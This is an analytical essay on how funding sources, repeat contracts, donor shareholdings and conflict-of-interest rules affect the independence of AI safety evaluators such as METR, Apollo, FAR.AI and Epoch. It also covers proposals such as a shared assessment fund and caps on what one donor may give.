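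FAR.AI caps its revenue from for-profit AI developers at 10 percent of its total annual revenue. To take $1 million from developers, it must raise at least $9 million elsewhere. The cap also covers money from charitable bodies acting on a developer's behalf, which GovAI's and IAPS's refusals of company money don't rule out. Because the cap applies to all developers together, losing any one of them would reduce FAR.AI's income by at most a tenth, which most organizations could survive without layoffs.

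FAR.AI also protects its right to publish, and has turned down contracts that would have stopped it from publishing non-confidential insights. It may delay publication to prevent harm, for example until a company has fixed a vulnerability, but not to shield a company from competition. It promises to disclose what fraction of its revenue comes from consulting for developers, and to acknowledge paid work in its papers.

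FAR.AI signs non-disclosure agreements and may assign the intellectual property in its work to the client, so it often can't discuss its pre-release tests of models. It promises never to sign away its freedom to comment on public models. That promise covers most of what the public needs, but it doesn't help if a company uses a dangerous model internally and never releases it.

Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings companies, academics and civil society groups together to develop guidance on AI, relies much more openly on company money. Apple, Amazon, Meta, Google/DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft gave it multi-year grants at the start, and each for-profit partner now makes an annual contribution. According to Partnership on AI's *Transparency and Governance*, its primary corporate funding is always for general support, so a company can't pay for a particular project or contribute in exchange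 for a service.

This prevents a company such as Amazon from commissioning a favorable report on warehouse robots. It does little to limit a company's power to stop giving altogether. General support pays for salaries and rent, so withdrawing it could do more damage than cancelling a single project. Companies also have half the seats on the partnership's board. Directors don't decide the outcomes of projects, but they approve the overall research framework. Six large companies that disliked a subject could try to keep it out of the framework so that the staff never started a project on it. The partnership's rules would suit a forum where industry and its critics negotiate better than they would suit an independent watchdog.

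Epoch AI relies mainly on donations and publishes a list of the organizations it works for. Unusually for this field, the list shows which companies have worked with Epoch more than once. OpenAI appears for work on FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, in both 2024/25 and 2026. Google DeepMind and xAI hired Epoch to evaluate models in 2025, and Anthropic worked with it on a small benchmark pilot in 2024. The list also includes investment firms, the UK government and METR.

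The list gives no fees, however, and Epoch may leave out engagements worth less than $30,000. It would look the same whether OpenAI supplied 2 percent of Epoch's income, which Epoch would hardly miss, or 20 percent, whose loss would matter. Publishing each client's share of income in broad bands would show how much Epoch depends on each one without revealing exact prices.

Before accepting work, Epoch asks whether it will have full editorial independence over anything it publishes and whether the results will be public. It sometimes agrees to keep results private, for example when advising governments on sensitive matters. It also invests some of its funds in AI and semiconductor stocks, as part of a diversified portfolio. Epoch argues that these investments would give it more money in the scenarios where its work matters most. This is sensible hedging, but it also means that an organization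 that measures AI progress benefits when investors are optimistic about AI. Epoch discloses these investments but does not name the stocks.

### OpenAI's grants to policy groups

AI companies also fund organizations that don't sell evaluations. In April 2026 OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* set out ideas for spreading the benefits of AI and offered grants of up to $100,000 for work that builds on them. More than 400 people and organizations applied. In August OpenAI chose 14 projects, which will share $1 million in cash, an average of about $71,000 each, and up to $1 million in API credits.

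Chalfant (2026), in *OpenAI funds new think tank projects*, notes that the American recipients come from across the political spectrum. The conservative American Enterprise Institute, for example, is working with the liberal Urban Institute on how AI could disrupt employment. Other projects concern OpenAI's interests more directly. The Tax Foundation will assess ways to tax an economy that uses more AI, and the Abundance Institute will study how US states can expand electricity supply to meet demand from data centres. The Institute for Security and Technology will propose warning signs and responses for AI systems that improve themselves without adequate control.

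OpenAI's call for applications, *Industrial Policy Grants* (2026), asked each applicant to identify the OpenAI proposal that its work would "develop, evaluate, or challenge". Applicants could disagree with OpenAI, but their work had to address one of its proposals. A think tank that wanted to study whether OpenAI should be allowed to build its next model would have had trouble meeting this requirement. Abdalla and Abdalla described the same kind of agenda-setting in tobacco funding.

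Neither the call nor the announcement specifies who has editorial control, whether OpenAI may review drafts, or whether grantees may publish findings it dislikes. OpenAI has invited challenges to its ideas, which suggests that it doesn't plan to censor them, but an explicit clause would be easy to add and would protect grantees better. A recipient's notice may also disclose little. The Progressive Policy Institute's *PPI in Semafor* (2026) reposts the opening of Chalfant's article, which gives the total for all 14 projects, but doesn't include the size or conditions of the institute's own grant.

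A one-off grant of $71,000 is unlikely to make a large think tank dependent on OpenAI. For a small group, it could pay for most of a year of a researcher's time, and the prospect of another grant could matter more than the first. OpenAI called the programme a pilot, and the projects run for only six months, so grantees will be finishing their reports at about the time they start to wonder whether there will be a second round.

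### The next contract

The same difficulty affects evaluators, and a ban on contingent payment doesn't solve it. Suppose an evaluator charges $300,000 per assessment and expects one client to order four assessments a year for three years. That future work is worth $3.6 million. If a harsh report makes the client 20 percentage points more likely to leave, it costs the evaluator $720,000 in expected income, more than twice the fee for the report. The evaluator therefore has a financial reason to be lenient, even though nothing in the contract for the current assessment depends on the result.

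Apollo has repeat clients. Foresight Institute's *Marius Hobbhahn*, a profile of Apollo's chief executive, lists seven models, four from OpenAI and three from Anthropic, whose system cards (the documents in which developers describe their safety tests) include Apollo's evaluations. The companies may keep returning because Apollo is good at its job, because they find it agreeable, or both.

A recent dispute is some evidence that Apollo will risk upsetting a client. In November 2026, it announced that six of its staff would spend four months inside OpenAI, assessing how the company's models behave during training, testing and internal use (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Within three weeks, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained publicly that OpenAI had interpreted the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes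 (*Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026). OpenAI called this a mischaracterization (Faisal, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, 2026).

An evaluator afraid of losing OpenAI's business would probably have kept quiet about its access. Apollo had also secured better publication terms than those in OpenAI's earlier contract excerpts. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how redactions affect its conclusions. Still, complaining about access is safer than publishing a result that delays a product. It even protects Apollo's reputation, since a narrow assessment would reflect badly on Apollo too. Apollo is also one of only a few organizations able to do this work, so OpenAI can't easily replace it. A newer evaluator with a single large client would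 find it much harder to complain.

Refusing payment removes only part of an evaluator's dependence on the company it assesses. Transluce, a nonprofit that investigates AI behaviour, is assessing OpenAI from inside without payment. But OpenAI covers the computing costs, approves the staff and decides on any request for further access, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The two plan a deeper assessment in early 2027, with details still to be settled. Transluce therefore has a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI, as does METR, which takes no company money. A paid evaluator has the same reason, and its salaries also depend on clients hiring it again.

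Nobody has yet shown whether this second pressure changes what evaluators report. Researchers could test this by giving a paid and an unpaid evaluator the same model and the same access, without letting them confer, and checking whether the paid one's findings were consistently more favorable. Until someone does that, it seems wise to assume some effect and limit it. FAR.AI's 10 percent cap is the best existing rule for this. Long contracts that a client can't cancel because of an unwelcome finding would also help, though the evaluator would still worry about renewal.

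### A shared assessment fund

Koivula and Tlaie propose that frontier AI companies pay into a common fund, which would select and pay the assessors so that companies don't choose their own. Each company might contribute 0.05 percent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million for companies that spend between $19 billion and $100 billion. Four companies contributing $10 million each would raise $40 million. By comparison, METR estimated that its three main lines of work could use about $15 million in 2026.

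The idea has a precedent in industrial safety. After a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded a boiler inspection association that grew into the TÜV inspection system. For AI, Koivula and Tlaie want an independent nonprofit to run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. It would set entry requirements for assessors, approve testing methods, and rotate assessors so that none worked with the same company for too long. A protected channel would let assessors report interference, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions.

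This would largely remove an assessor's incentive to please a company in order to win its next contract. If an assessor wrote a harsh report on Google, Google could not give the next job to a more lenient competitor. New evaluators could also find work without first persuading a developer to hire them. Companies would pay for testing, so charities would not have to subsidize them.

Assessors would still depend on the fund for future work. If companies influenced its board, an assessor who was strict with all of them could lose work, just as an assessor hired directly by one company could lose work by offending it. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum provide the first money and convene the founding members. Because the Forum is an industry body, that would be a poor start unless it gave up control quickly. Assigning assessors at random would limit favouritism. In an experiment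 in the Indian state of Gujarat that combined random assignment with pay from a central pool, factory auditors reported more truthfully.

The fund also can't make companies give assessors enough access, a need that Koivula and Tlaie recognize. OpenAI could accept an assessor chosen by someone else and still give it access to only one part of one model's training. The fund wouldn't stop an assessor from hoping for a job at a company it tests, or a company from insisting on redactions. Those problems would need separate rules on cooling-off periods and publication.

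The fund as described would also rely on voluntary contributions. A company that disliked several reports in a row could cut its payment or leave, and its competitors would then have to decide whether to keep paying for scrutiny it had escaped. A compulsory levy would prevent this and remove the companies' strongest argument for seats on the fund's board, because they would be paying a tax instead of making a gift.

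## Is an organization independent if its donors hold shares in AI companies?

An evaluator can refuse every payment from AI companies and still depend on donations from people who invested in one. METR became the main example in the autumn of 2026, when it started working inside Anthropic's offices. Some of its money came from charities whose donors had bought Anthropic shares years earlier, and critics said this made METR independent in name only. They also objected to its staff's friendships and job prospects, and to its reliance on access that Anthropic could withdraw.

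The donors' shares are a real financial interest, but they probably give an evaluator less reason to soften a particular report than a job offer or the fear of losing access does. Evaluators' own rules only partly cover all three.

### From the September pledges to the November agreements

An embedded evaluator is an outside team given access close to an employee's so that it can assess an AI company's models and safety practices. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to admitting one. The evaluators would check that Anthropic kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess how the company trains its models. Amodei compared them to supervisors who work alongside a bank's staff. Sam Altman made a similar pledge for OpenAI on September 12, according to Mowshowitz, and Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella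 of Microsoft also called for outside evaluators.

The newsletter writer SE Gyges rejected the banking comparison four days after Altman's pledge, in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026). Gyges pointed out that a bank supervisor works for the government and has legal authority, while METR's staff would be guests whom Anthropic could ask to leave.

On September 18 the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve research organizations, published an open letter with five conditions for credible embedding. More than 100 people signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), including Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. So did people from METR, Transluce, FAR.AI and AVERI, whose own organizations might have to meet the conditions. The signatories want companies to:

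- use evaluators that are independent and keep full editorial control
- admit several organizations with different expertise, and let them disagree in public
- allow publication, with redactions only for a limited time and for a few listed reasons
- protect evaluators from retaliation, including the loss of their funding
- give them the access that senior employees doing similar work would have

The first condition's minimum standard bars frontier AI companies from owning or governing the evaluator or having other significant business with it. It also bars the evaluator from accepting any reward that depends on its findings, but it doesn't cover donors. An evaluator could meet the standard while getting its whole budget from the largest shareholder of the company it assesses, as long as the shareholder was a person or a charity and not another AI company.

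On the same day, Anthropic announced a deal that fits the letter's minimum poorly. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Faculty, the consulting firm's AI business, will test Anthropic's models and safeguards, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture but concedes that pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture also helps businesses adopt AI, so it may well have other dealings with Anthropic. But Accenture is unlikely to become financially dependent on Anthropic, because its annual revenue is around $70 billion. Even if Anthropic's whole billion went to Accenture, $200 million a year would be about 0.3 percent of that revenue. Faculty would depend on the money much more than its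 parent would.

On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) stated that independent evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. This is stricter about shares than the letter, but it too concerns the evaluator's holdings rather than its donors'. In the same statement, Anthropic announced METR's placement in its offices and noted that it had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

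The placement gave METR better terms than it had before. *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, a post on the Alignment Forum, quotes an earlier statement in which METR called its tests for companies informal pilots and said it had no formal arrangements with them yet. METR later reviewed Anthropic's August 2026 risk report under an agreement that let Anthropic veto publication. According to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), Anthropic made no redactions, and its feedback led to only minor changes, none of them to the conclusions. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that Anthropic has no veto over METR's conclusions under the October terms.

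Anthropic does have redaction rights, and it used them heavily on a study METR published in November of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), gives METR's main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that material, and it listed the important redactions in a table.

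That arrangement is reasonable for a company with real secrets, but it makes METR's independence matter more, because readers who can't see the evidence have to trust the people who did. METR's older arrangements also overlapped with the new one for a while. Four days later, METR (2026) published a summary of tests it had carried out on a new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, under an unpaid agreement. METR drafted the text and approved the final version, but Anthropic could edit it in between, so the letter's signatories would presumably not say that METR had full editorial control.

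OpenAI followed on November 16, reaching agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, in which a model is rewarded for success at tasks, and can set its own priorities for that work. Goodfire will monitor and debug training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers, which Mowshowitz thinks looks like contract work. He welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the agreements fell short of Altman's pledge because they gave assessors narrower access than an employee has.

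### What the donors own, and whom they fund

The best primary record of the donors' early investments in Anthropic is the company's May 2021 announcement of its $124 million funding round. It names Jaan Tallinn as the lead investor and lists Dustin Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, among the participants. It doesn't show how much each invested or what shares they own now.

The figures for the stake's value are much less reliable. Bass's claim that Good Ventures' stake grew from $500 million to more than $7.7 billion implies a 15-fold rise in about 16 months. Anthropic's valuation rose about as much, from $61.5 billion in March 2025 to roughly a trillion dollars, so the larger figure may have been calculated by multiplying the smaller one by the growth in valuation. That method would ignore any shares Good Ventures sold, and it would overstate the stake if Anthropic had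 issued new shares to other investors in the meantime.

Official filings show only part of what donors hold. The prospectus for a US share offering names holders of more than 5 percent of the shares, but 5 percent of a trillion-dollar company is $50 billion, so a $7.7 billion stake would fall far below the threshold. American private foundations must report their investments in public annual tax returns, but these come out long after the year they describe and omit shares that a donor owns personally or through a separate company. Until Moskovitz, Tallinn or their charities disclose what they held on a given date, it is safe to say only that they invested early and that any shares they kept have gained enormously in value.

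Coefficient Giving, which distributes Moskovitz and Tuna's money, has funded Apollo Research and Epoch AI directly. METR does not list Coefficient or Good Ventures among its funders. The funding sources it names include Schmidt Sciences, pooled funds run by Longview Philanthropy, and grants recommended through Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund. It also names several charities with no obvious link to Anthropic, such as the Pew Charitable Trusts and the Packard Foundation. METR's most visible financial links to early Anthropic investors are therefore through Tallinn and Schmidt, although its critics have focused on Moskovitz.

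Gyges traces two routes from Moskovitz's money to METR. Coefficient funded the Alignment Research Center, the nonprofit from which METR split off. More recently, METR received $10 million from a Coefficient-funded programme at the RAND Corporation, a large American think tank. Gyges suspects that RAND got the money on the understanding that it would go to METR, but admits to having no proof. METR's funding is exposed even without such an understanding, because RAND's programme might have less to pass on if Coefficient had less to give.

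Defenders can reply that some of these shares now belong to charities. Joe Bak-Coleman, a researcher who published two critiques of the Forum, expected this reply. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) links to a profile of a couple who are giving away a $20 billion Facebook fortune, evidently Moskovitz and Tuna. If Moskovitz has given his shares to a foundation, he can't spend the gains on himself, so the crude charge that he is protecting his own fortune fails. But a foundation can make fewer grants if its shares lose value, so a donor who cares about those grants still has a reason to want the price to rise.

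### METR's test for conflicts

METR's conflict-of-interest policy commits it to reducing conflicts where possible and disclosing the rest in its reports on companies. To decide whether a conflict matters, staff use a thought experiment, which Bak-Coleman quotes, in which they list every potential conflict of the people working on an assessment and what each person contributed. They then ask whether a reasonable person outside METR would have "materially less trust in the assessment" after reading the list.

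Suppose a researcher left Anthropic eight months ago and still owns $2 million of its shares. Most outsiders wouldn't care much if she set up the computers for a study of Anthropic, but they would if she wrote the conclusion that its safeguards were adequate, so METR should have someone else write it. The test works well here because it depends on the person's role as well as her ties. It also covers interests that a fixed list would miss, such as a feud with a former manager.

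Its weakness is that METR has to guess how an outsider would react. People who have long worked in the field may consider a friendship with an Anthropic employee normal, while a member of the public would find it alarming. METR could easily check its guesses by showing two groups of outsiders the same report, disclosing the conflicts of interest to only one group, and comparing how much each group trusts it.

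As worded, the test also covers only staff who work on the assessment. Bak-Coleman applies it to the whole network of donors, companies and evaluators, and asks how people would react if the companies were BP and Shell and the money came from a charity called "Carboniferous Giving". METR doesn't commit in its policy to passing that broader test. But the question is fair, since a reasonable outsider would probably care about a donor's shares at least as much as about some staff ties.

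The oil comparison is inconclusive, though. The Rockefeller Brothers Fund, built on an oil fortune, has paid for campaigns against oil companies, so donors don't always protect the industry their money came from. In 2014 the fund announced that it would sell its fossil fuel investments, which made its criticism easier to believe.

### What AEF-1 requires

The AI Evaluator Forum's standard, AEF-1, sets minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations. METR used it for its Frontier Risk Report, and Transluce and SecureBio have also adopted it. Bak-Coleman (2026) examined the standard's conflict rules in a second critique, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, on December 3, after people involved in the project pointed him to the standard. The table combines the clauses he discusses with the payment rule from the Forum's letter.

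| Tie | What the Forum requires | What gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Control | The company under assessment must not control the evaluator organizationally or financially | Control by a competitor |
| Ownership | Disclosure of any stake a competitor holds in the evaluator | The stake itself, once disclosed |
| Payment | No reward that depends on findings and no other significant business (from the letter) | Hope of a further contract |
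| Employment | An answer on whether evaluation staff also work for the company or a direct competitor | Recent jobs, past consulting, pending offers |
| Family | Attention to shares held directly by a spouse, spousal equivalent or dependant | Shares held by a sibling or close friend |
| Donors | No specific question about donors' shares | An undisclosed stake in the company under assessment |

The control clause would allow OpenAI to control an evaluator that assesses Anthropic, and Anthropic to control one that assesses OpenAI. Goodfire comes closest to a real example. Anthropic invested in it in April 2025, and it now assesses OpenAI's training. If Anthropic still holds the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would allow the work to continue. Bak-Coleman notes that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire, and a small stake wouldn't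 give it much.

To show how the gaps combine, Bak-Coleman imagines a founder who gives his shares in an AI company to his sister, leaves the company, and starts an evaluator with money from a charity run by one of the company's investors. While he is assessing the company, his sister offers him a job there at four times his salary. He writes a favourable report and accepts the job. Bak-Coleman says no specific question in AEF-1's checklist would catch any of this.

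AEF-1 also has a general clause requiring the evaluator to clearly disclose potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation. Read in good faith, that clause covers the sister, the charity and the job offer, so the founder would have broken the standard. But he could still have ticked every box on the checklist and looked compliant. The Forum could fix most of this flaw in the checklist by adding a few questions: who are the evaluator's largest donors, what do they own in the company or its competitors, and has anyone on the team worked for or negotiated with either in the past four years? The last question would roughly match the policy of the scientific journal *PNAS*, which treats competing interests as relevant for 48 months.

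### Jobs, friendships and future access

One case Bak-Coleman found closely resembles his hypothetical one. An evaluator on METR's November assessment of Anthropic was in talks with the company about a job. The checklist correctly recorded that no one on the team worked for Anthropic at the time. Bak-Coleman cites METR's own published disclosures for the job talks. METR's strongest reply is that it did not hide the conflict, and critics could find it because METR published it.

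Still, it would have been better to take that person off the assessment. A job at a frontier company, where pay can reach millions of dollars a year, can matter far more to an individual than changes in METR's budget. An evaluator could reasonably fear that a harsh report would end the job talks. Anyone who starts talking to a company about a job should tell METR at once and stop working on that company. This rule is simple to follow because staff know when they are negotiating. METR's shortage of qualified people may explain why it kept the person on, but its reports can't be much more reliable than the people who write them.

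Former jobs are a weaker reason for concern. Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and then worked on the Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI among others. Luke Hewitt advised OpenAI on how persuasive AI might be, contributed to its safety documentation for GPT-4o, and later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated the same model. Neither relationship counted as simultaneous employment. Bak-Coleman doesn't show that either man's findings were too favorable, and he writes that his concern is the structure, not individuals.

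The usual defense of former employees is that they have sold their shares or changed their minds about the company. Selling removes the direct financial interest, as long as the sale was complete and the evaluator can confirm it, but the person may still feel loyal to old colleagues or reluctant to criticize a system they helped build. A former employee may also be unusually harsh, or unusually good at spotting what the company would prefer to hide. Excluding everyone who has worked at a frontier company would deprive evaluators of some of their best staff. It makes more sense to disclose the job and its dates, and to keep people from judging their own past work.

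Gyges puts more weight on friendship. METR had disclosed that some staff have "strong social ties" to AI company employees and that it worked from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Holden Karnofsky, a former head of Open Philanthropy whom METR thanked in some of its early work, is now at Anthropic and married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Several METR staff also previously held prominent roles at Open Philanthropy. Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties to a client would have to withdraw from the audit.

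A company's critics are right to notice these ties, but their effect is hard to judge, because "some staff" could mean two people who never work on Anthropic or most of the team working in its offices. Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts and publish the result. This is a good idea and would cost little. The firm could check private relationships without publicly naming anyone's partner, reporting only how many people on each assessment had a close tie and whether they helped reach its conclusions.

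Gyges also objects that METR is tiny next to Anthropic, which has thousands of employees. METR's size limits how much it can examine, but it has no bearing on whether METR would report what it found, so a small evaluator can still be independent.

The threat of losing access is harder to address through disclosure. METR now has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, and either company could decline to renew if it disliked METR's conclusions. Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 cannot deal with this, and he is probably right, since a standard adopted by evaluators doesn't control whether a company invites them back. In its letter, the Forum at least asks the companies themselves not to retaliate and to let evaluators speak directly to their boards. A company could go further by signing an agreement for a fixed period of, say, three years, which it could end early only for specified breaches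 such as a leak. An evaluator could then publish several unwelcome reports before it had to think about renewal.

### How much a share price could matter

The size of an indirect exposure depends on how much of the donor's wealth is in the company, how much of the evaluator's income comes from the donor, and how far the shares fall. Suppose a foundation has 60 percent of its assets in one AI company and provides 40 percent of an evaluator's income. If the shares halve, the foundation loses 30 percent of its assets. If its grants fall by the same proportion, the evaluator loses 30 percent of 40 percent, or 12 percent of its income:

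0.60 × 0.50 × 0.40 = 0.12

An evaluator with a budget of $20 million would lose $2.4 million, which could mean laying off several researchers. If the shares doubled instead, its budget would grow by 24 percent. A real foundation would probably respond more slowly, because many try to keep their giving steady from year to year. If the foundation in this example based its grants on its average assets over three years, the evaluator would lose only 4 percent of its budget in the first year.

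This shows that the evaluator would lose income if the company did badly, but not that it would gain much from a lenient report, because few reports would halve a company's value. Suppose a harsh report lowered the share price by 2 percent. The foundation's assets would fall by 1.2 percent and the evaluator's income by 0.48 percent, or $96,000. The paid evaluator in the earlier example stood to lose $720,000 in expected future work by offending a single client. Avoiding the $96,000 loss would also have to outweigh the damage to the evaluator's reputation if it hid a danger that later became public.

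The foundation has much more at stake. If it has $10 billion in assets, including $6 billion in the company's shares, a 2 percent fall in the share price costs it $120 million. Its annual grant to the evaluator is only $8 million. A foundation that cared mainly about its portfolio would have a strong reason to discourage harsh reports, and it could threaten to withdraw the grant. The evaluator would then stand to lose 40 percent of its income, compared with half of one percent if the grant merely shrank in line with the foundation's assets. So the donor's power to stop giving matters far more than the automatic effect of share prices on grants.

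Whether donors would use that power depends on their motives, which can't be inferred from the figures. Moskovitz and Tallinn fund research on the dangers of AI because they take those dangers seriously, and a donor who wanted only to raise Anthropic's share price could spend the money more effectively than on research into faults in its models. None of the critics' essays documents a case in which either donor punished a grantee for criticizing Anthropic. But such pressure would be hard to detect, because a grantee might soften a sentence without being asked, or a funder might decline to renew a grant and give another reason.

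### Coefficient Giving's rules for its own staff

Coefficient Giving decides how much of Moskovitz and Tuna's money goes to each AI safety group, so its staff's conflicts matter as well as the donors'. Its *Conflict of Interest Policy*, a public summary of its internal rules, is more detailed than most policies in the field. It requires everyone who investigates or recommends grants to keep a list of relevant relationships and financial interests, and to update it at least once a year. The list covers family, romantic partners, close friends, former employers, mentors and anyone who supports them financially, wherever these might overlap with their grants.

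Coefficient's lawyers review the lists and decide how to handle each conflict, in consultation with its leadership. Suppose a staff member is assessing a $5 million request from an evaluator whose director is a close friend. The lawyers might just tell the people who approve the grant, have someone independent review the request, or take the staff member off it. They consider how close the tie is, how likely it is to cause bias or look unfair, and whether anyone else can do the work. Whatever they decide, the staff member must make sure that the approvers know about the friendship. This is especially important when only one other person has to approve the grant.

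Coefficient's staff must also disclose any gift worth more than $50 that they can't politely refuse, and need approval before accepting outside pay. Coefficient discourages them from joining the boards of grantees, because a board member owes loyalty to the grantee. Staff may not trade shares in companies on a restricted list, but the public summary doesn't name those companies. A trading ban would not by itself require new employees to sell shares they bought before joining, although grant investigators would have to list any that could create a conflict.

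These rules are sensible, but they apply to Coefficient's team members, and the summary doesn't mention shares owned by Good Ventures or its founders. A junior grant investigator with $20,000 of Anthropic stock might have to step aside from a grant to an evaluator of Anthropic, while under the policy the people funding the grant could take part in the decision even if they owned billions of dollars of the same stock.

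It would be awkward for donors to recuse themselves from decisions about their own money. The simplest remedy would be for Good Ventures to sell its AI shares, which has become easier since Anthropic's stock market listing. But a foundation worried about AI could use the shares as a hedge, as Epoch AI does with its own investments. If Good Ventures prefers to keep the shares, it could publish the size of its holding every year and let Coefficient make grants to evaluators without consulting the founders. Coefficient could also pay those grants several years in advance, because a donor can't threaten to withhold money that the evaluator already has.

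## Do donor caps and a wider range of funders reduce dependence?

An organization that gets most of its income from one donor is at risk if that donor leaves. It can reduce the risk by capping the share of income that may come from any one donor, or by finding more funders. Both measures help less than they appear to, because donors who look separate may have the same source of wealth or take the same advice.

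### The threat of exit

While Holden Karnofsky was at the funder Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, he told the 80,000 Hours podcast that grantees with one main funder worry about losing its money if they annoy it, because they have no other base of support. He thought this made for a bad relationship. A worried grantee is also unlikely to tell its funder that the funder's strategy is wrong.

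A donor can influence what an organization publishes without interfering. Imagine a think tank that gets $4 million of its $5 million budget from one foundation, which has never asked to see a draft. The director is considering a paper that attacks a policy the foundation's founder supports. If the foundation left, the think tank could pay only a fifth of its costs, so the director will think about the founder's reaction whether or not anyone mentions it. If the foundation gave only $1 million of the budget, losing it would mean some redundancies, and the director could more easily risk publishing the paper.

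Donors also leave for reasons unrelated to a grantee's conduct. In 2024 Good Ventures stopped funding several areas it had supported through Open Philanthropy. These areas made up less than 5 percent of its annual giving, but a group working in only one of them could have lost most of its budget. Alexander Berger apologized to the affected grantees and called such heavy reliance on one funder a "structural risk". In the discussion that followed, Moskovitz accepted that his decisions had had a chilling effect but said he hadn't intended it.

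Open Philanthropy provided more than half of the budget of many organizations in effective altruism, and sometimes 95 percent. Karnofsky said it was nervous about doing so but did not refuse, contrary to what some people believed. In some cases it estimated its share of the money available from all funders for a given kind of work and paid the same share of the grantee's budget, often about two thirds. This method divides costs fairly, but it makes each grantee as dependent on the largest funder as the whole field is.

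An organization can have several main funders and still get most of its money from one. In a statement from 2024 or earlier, GovAI said that most of its funding up to then had come from Open Philanthropy. It also had individual donors and named four other institutions as main funders, including the Long-Term Future Fund and Jaan Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund.

Dependence can also grow when a funder gives more. Epoch AI's *Our Funding* lists grants from Coefficient of about $8.6 million in 2025 and $26.1 million in 2026, including $22.7 million in general support in October 2026. Some of this money may cover more than one year, but to keep Coefficient's share of its 2026 donations to half or less, Epoch would have needed about $26 million from other donors.

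### Caps at digital rights groups

No AI governance organization appears to publish a numerical limit on what one donor may give. FAR.AI's 10 percent cap comes closest, but it applies only to money from AI developers. CAIDP Europe's *Funding Policy* is more typical. It rules out money that compromises the group's independence, including through relationships that may influence its priorities or policy positions, but leaves the group to decide when a grant is too large.

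Some digital rights groups set numerical caps on corporate funding. EDRi, a Brussels-based network of organizations that defend rights online, allows companies to provide at most 30 percent of its yearly budget. A single corporate donation may not exceed 7.5 percent of its total income in the previous year. EDRi lists Mozilla, DuckDuckGo, NordVPN and Vodafone Germany among its corporate donors in 2025. Losing any one of them would be inconvenient but would not endanger the network.

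The *Fundraising Policy* of the Austrian group epicenter.works uses the same percentages, limiting each company to 7.5 percent and the whole private sector to 30 percent, but exempts the group's own subsidiaries and joint ventures. Nexa Center's *Transparency and accountability* sets the limit for all for-profit funders at a third of the research centre's annual budget.

EDRi's board can allow donations above the limits case by case, so in practice the board must discuss such a donation but need not refuse it. Nexa handles exceptions better because its trustees must issue a binding recommendation, which the centre includes in its annual report. Outsiders can then see that the centre wanted to exceed its limit and what the trustees decided.

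These caps would do little to reduce dependence in AI governance organizations, because they limit donations from companies but not from foundations. EDRi could take its whole budget from one foundation without breaking its policy. GovAI and IAPS already refuse money from for-profit organizations, so adopting EDRi's caps would not change their funding. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, also refuses donations from AI companies. But it describes Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, as its largest donor "by far".

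### What a cap would cost

A strict cap on foundation funding would shrink the field's budget while one funder supplies so much of the money. Suppose a field receives $100 million a year, $55 million of it from one donor, which is close to Coefficient's likely share among the main AI safety funders in 2026. If every organization limited that donor to 50 percent of its income, the donor could give at most $45 million, matching all other donors combined, and $10 million would go unspent. With a 25 percent cap, it could give only $15 million, and total funding would fall to $60 million. Other donors might step in, but they would have to more than triple their giving for the field to use the large donor's full $55 million under that cap.

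Many organizations already try to limit their dependence voluntarily. According to Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), many of its top grantees want only a minority of their funding to come from one source such as Good Ventures. This can create an implicit match. If a group accepts no more from Good Ventures than it raises elsewhere, an extra dollar from another donor lets it take an extra dollar from Good Ventures. Coefficient has also occasionally offered formal one-to-one matches to encourage grantees to find other donors. (Karnofsky thought the real multiplier was less than one to one, since Open Philanthropy often went above half anyway.)

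But a match also magnifies losses. If a group with a strict 50 percent cap gets $5 million from its main funder and $5 million from others, and one of the others withdraws $1 million, the group must also turn down $1 million from its main funder, for a total loss of $2 million. A sensible cap would give the group a year or two to replace the lost donation.

New organizations need more time to meet a donor cap. *Funder-initiated startups*, an older post by Open Philanthropy, argues that a young nonprofit can't prove its value by earning revenue as a company can, so it will often "live or die by major funders' preferences". A cap that applied from the first day would prevent many such groups from starting. Phasing it in over, say, five years and limiting each donor to about half of the organization's funding, rather than a quarter, would make more sense.

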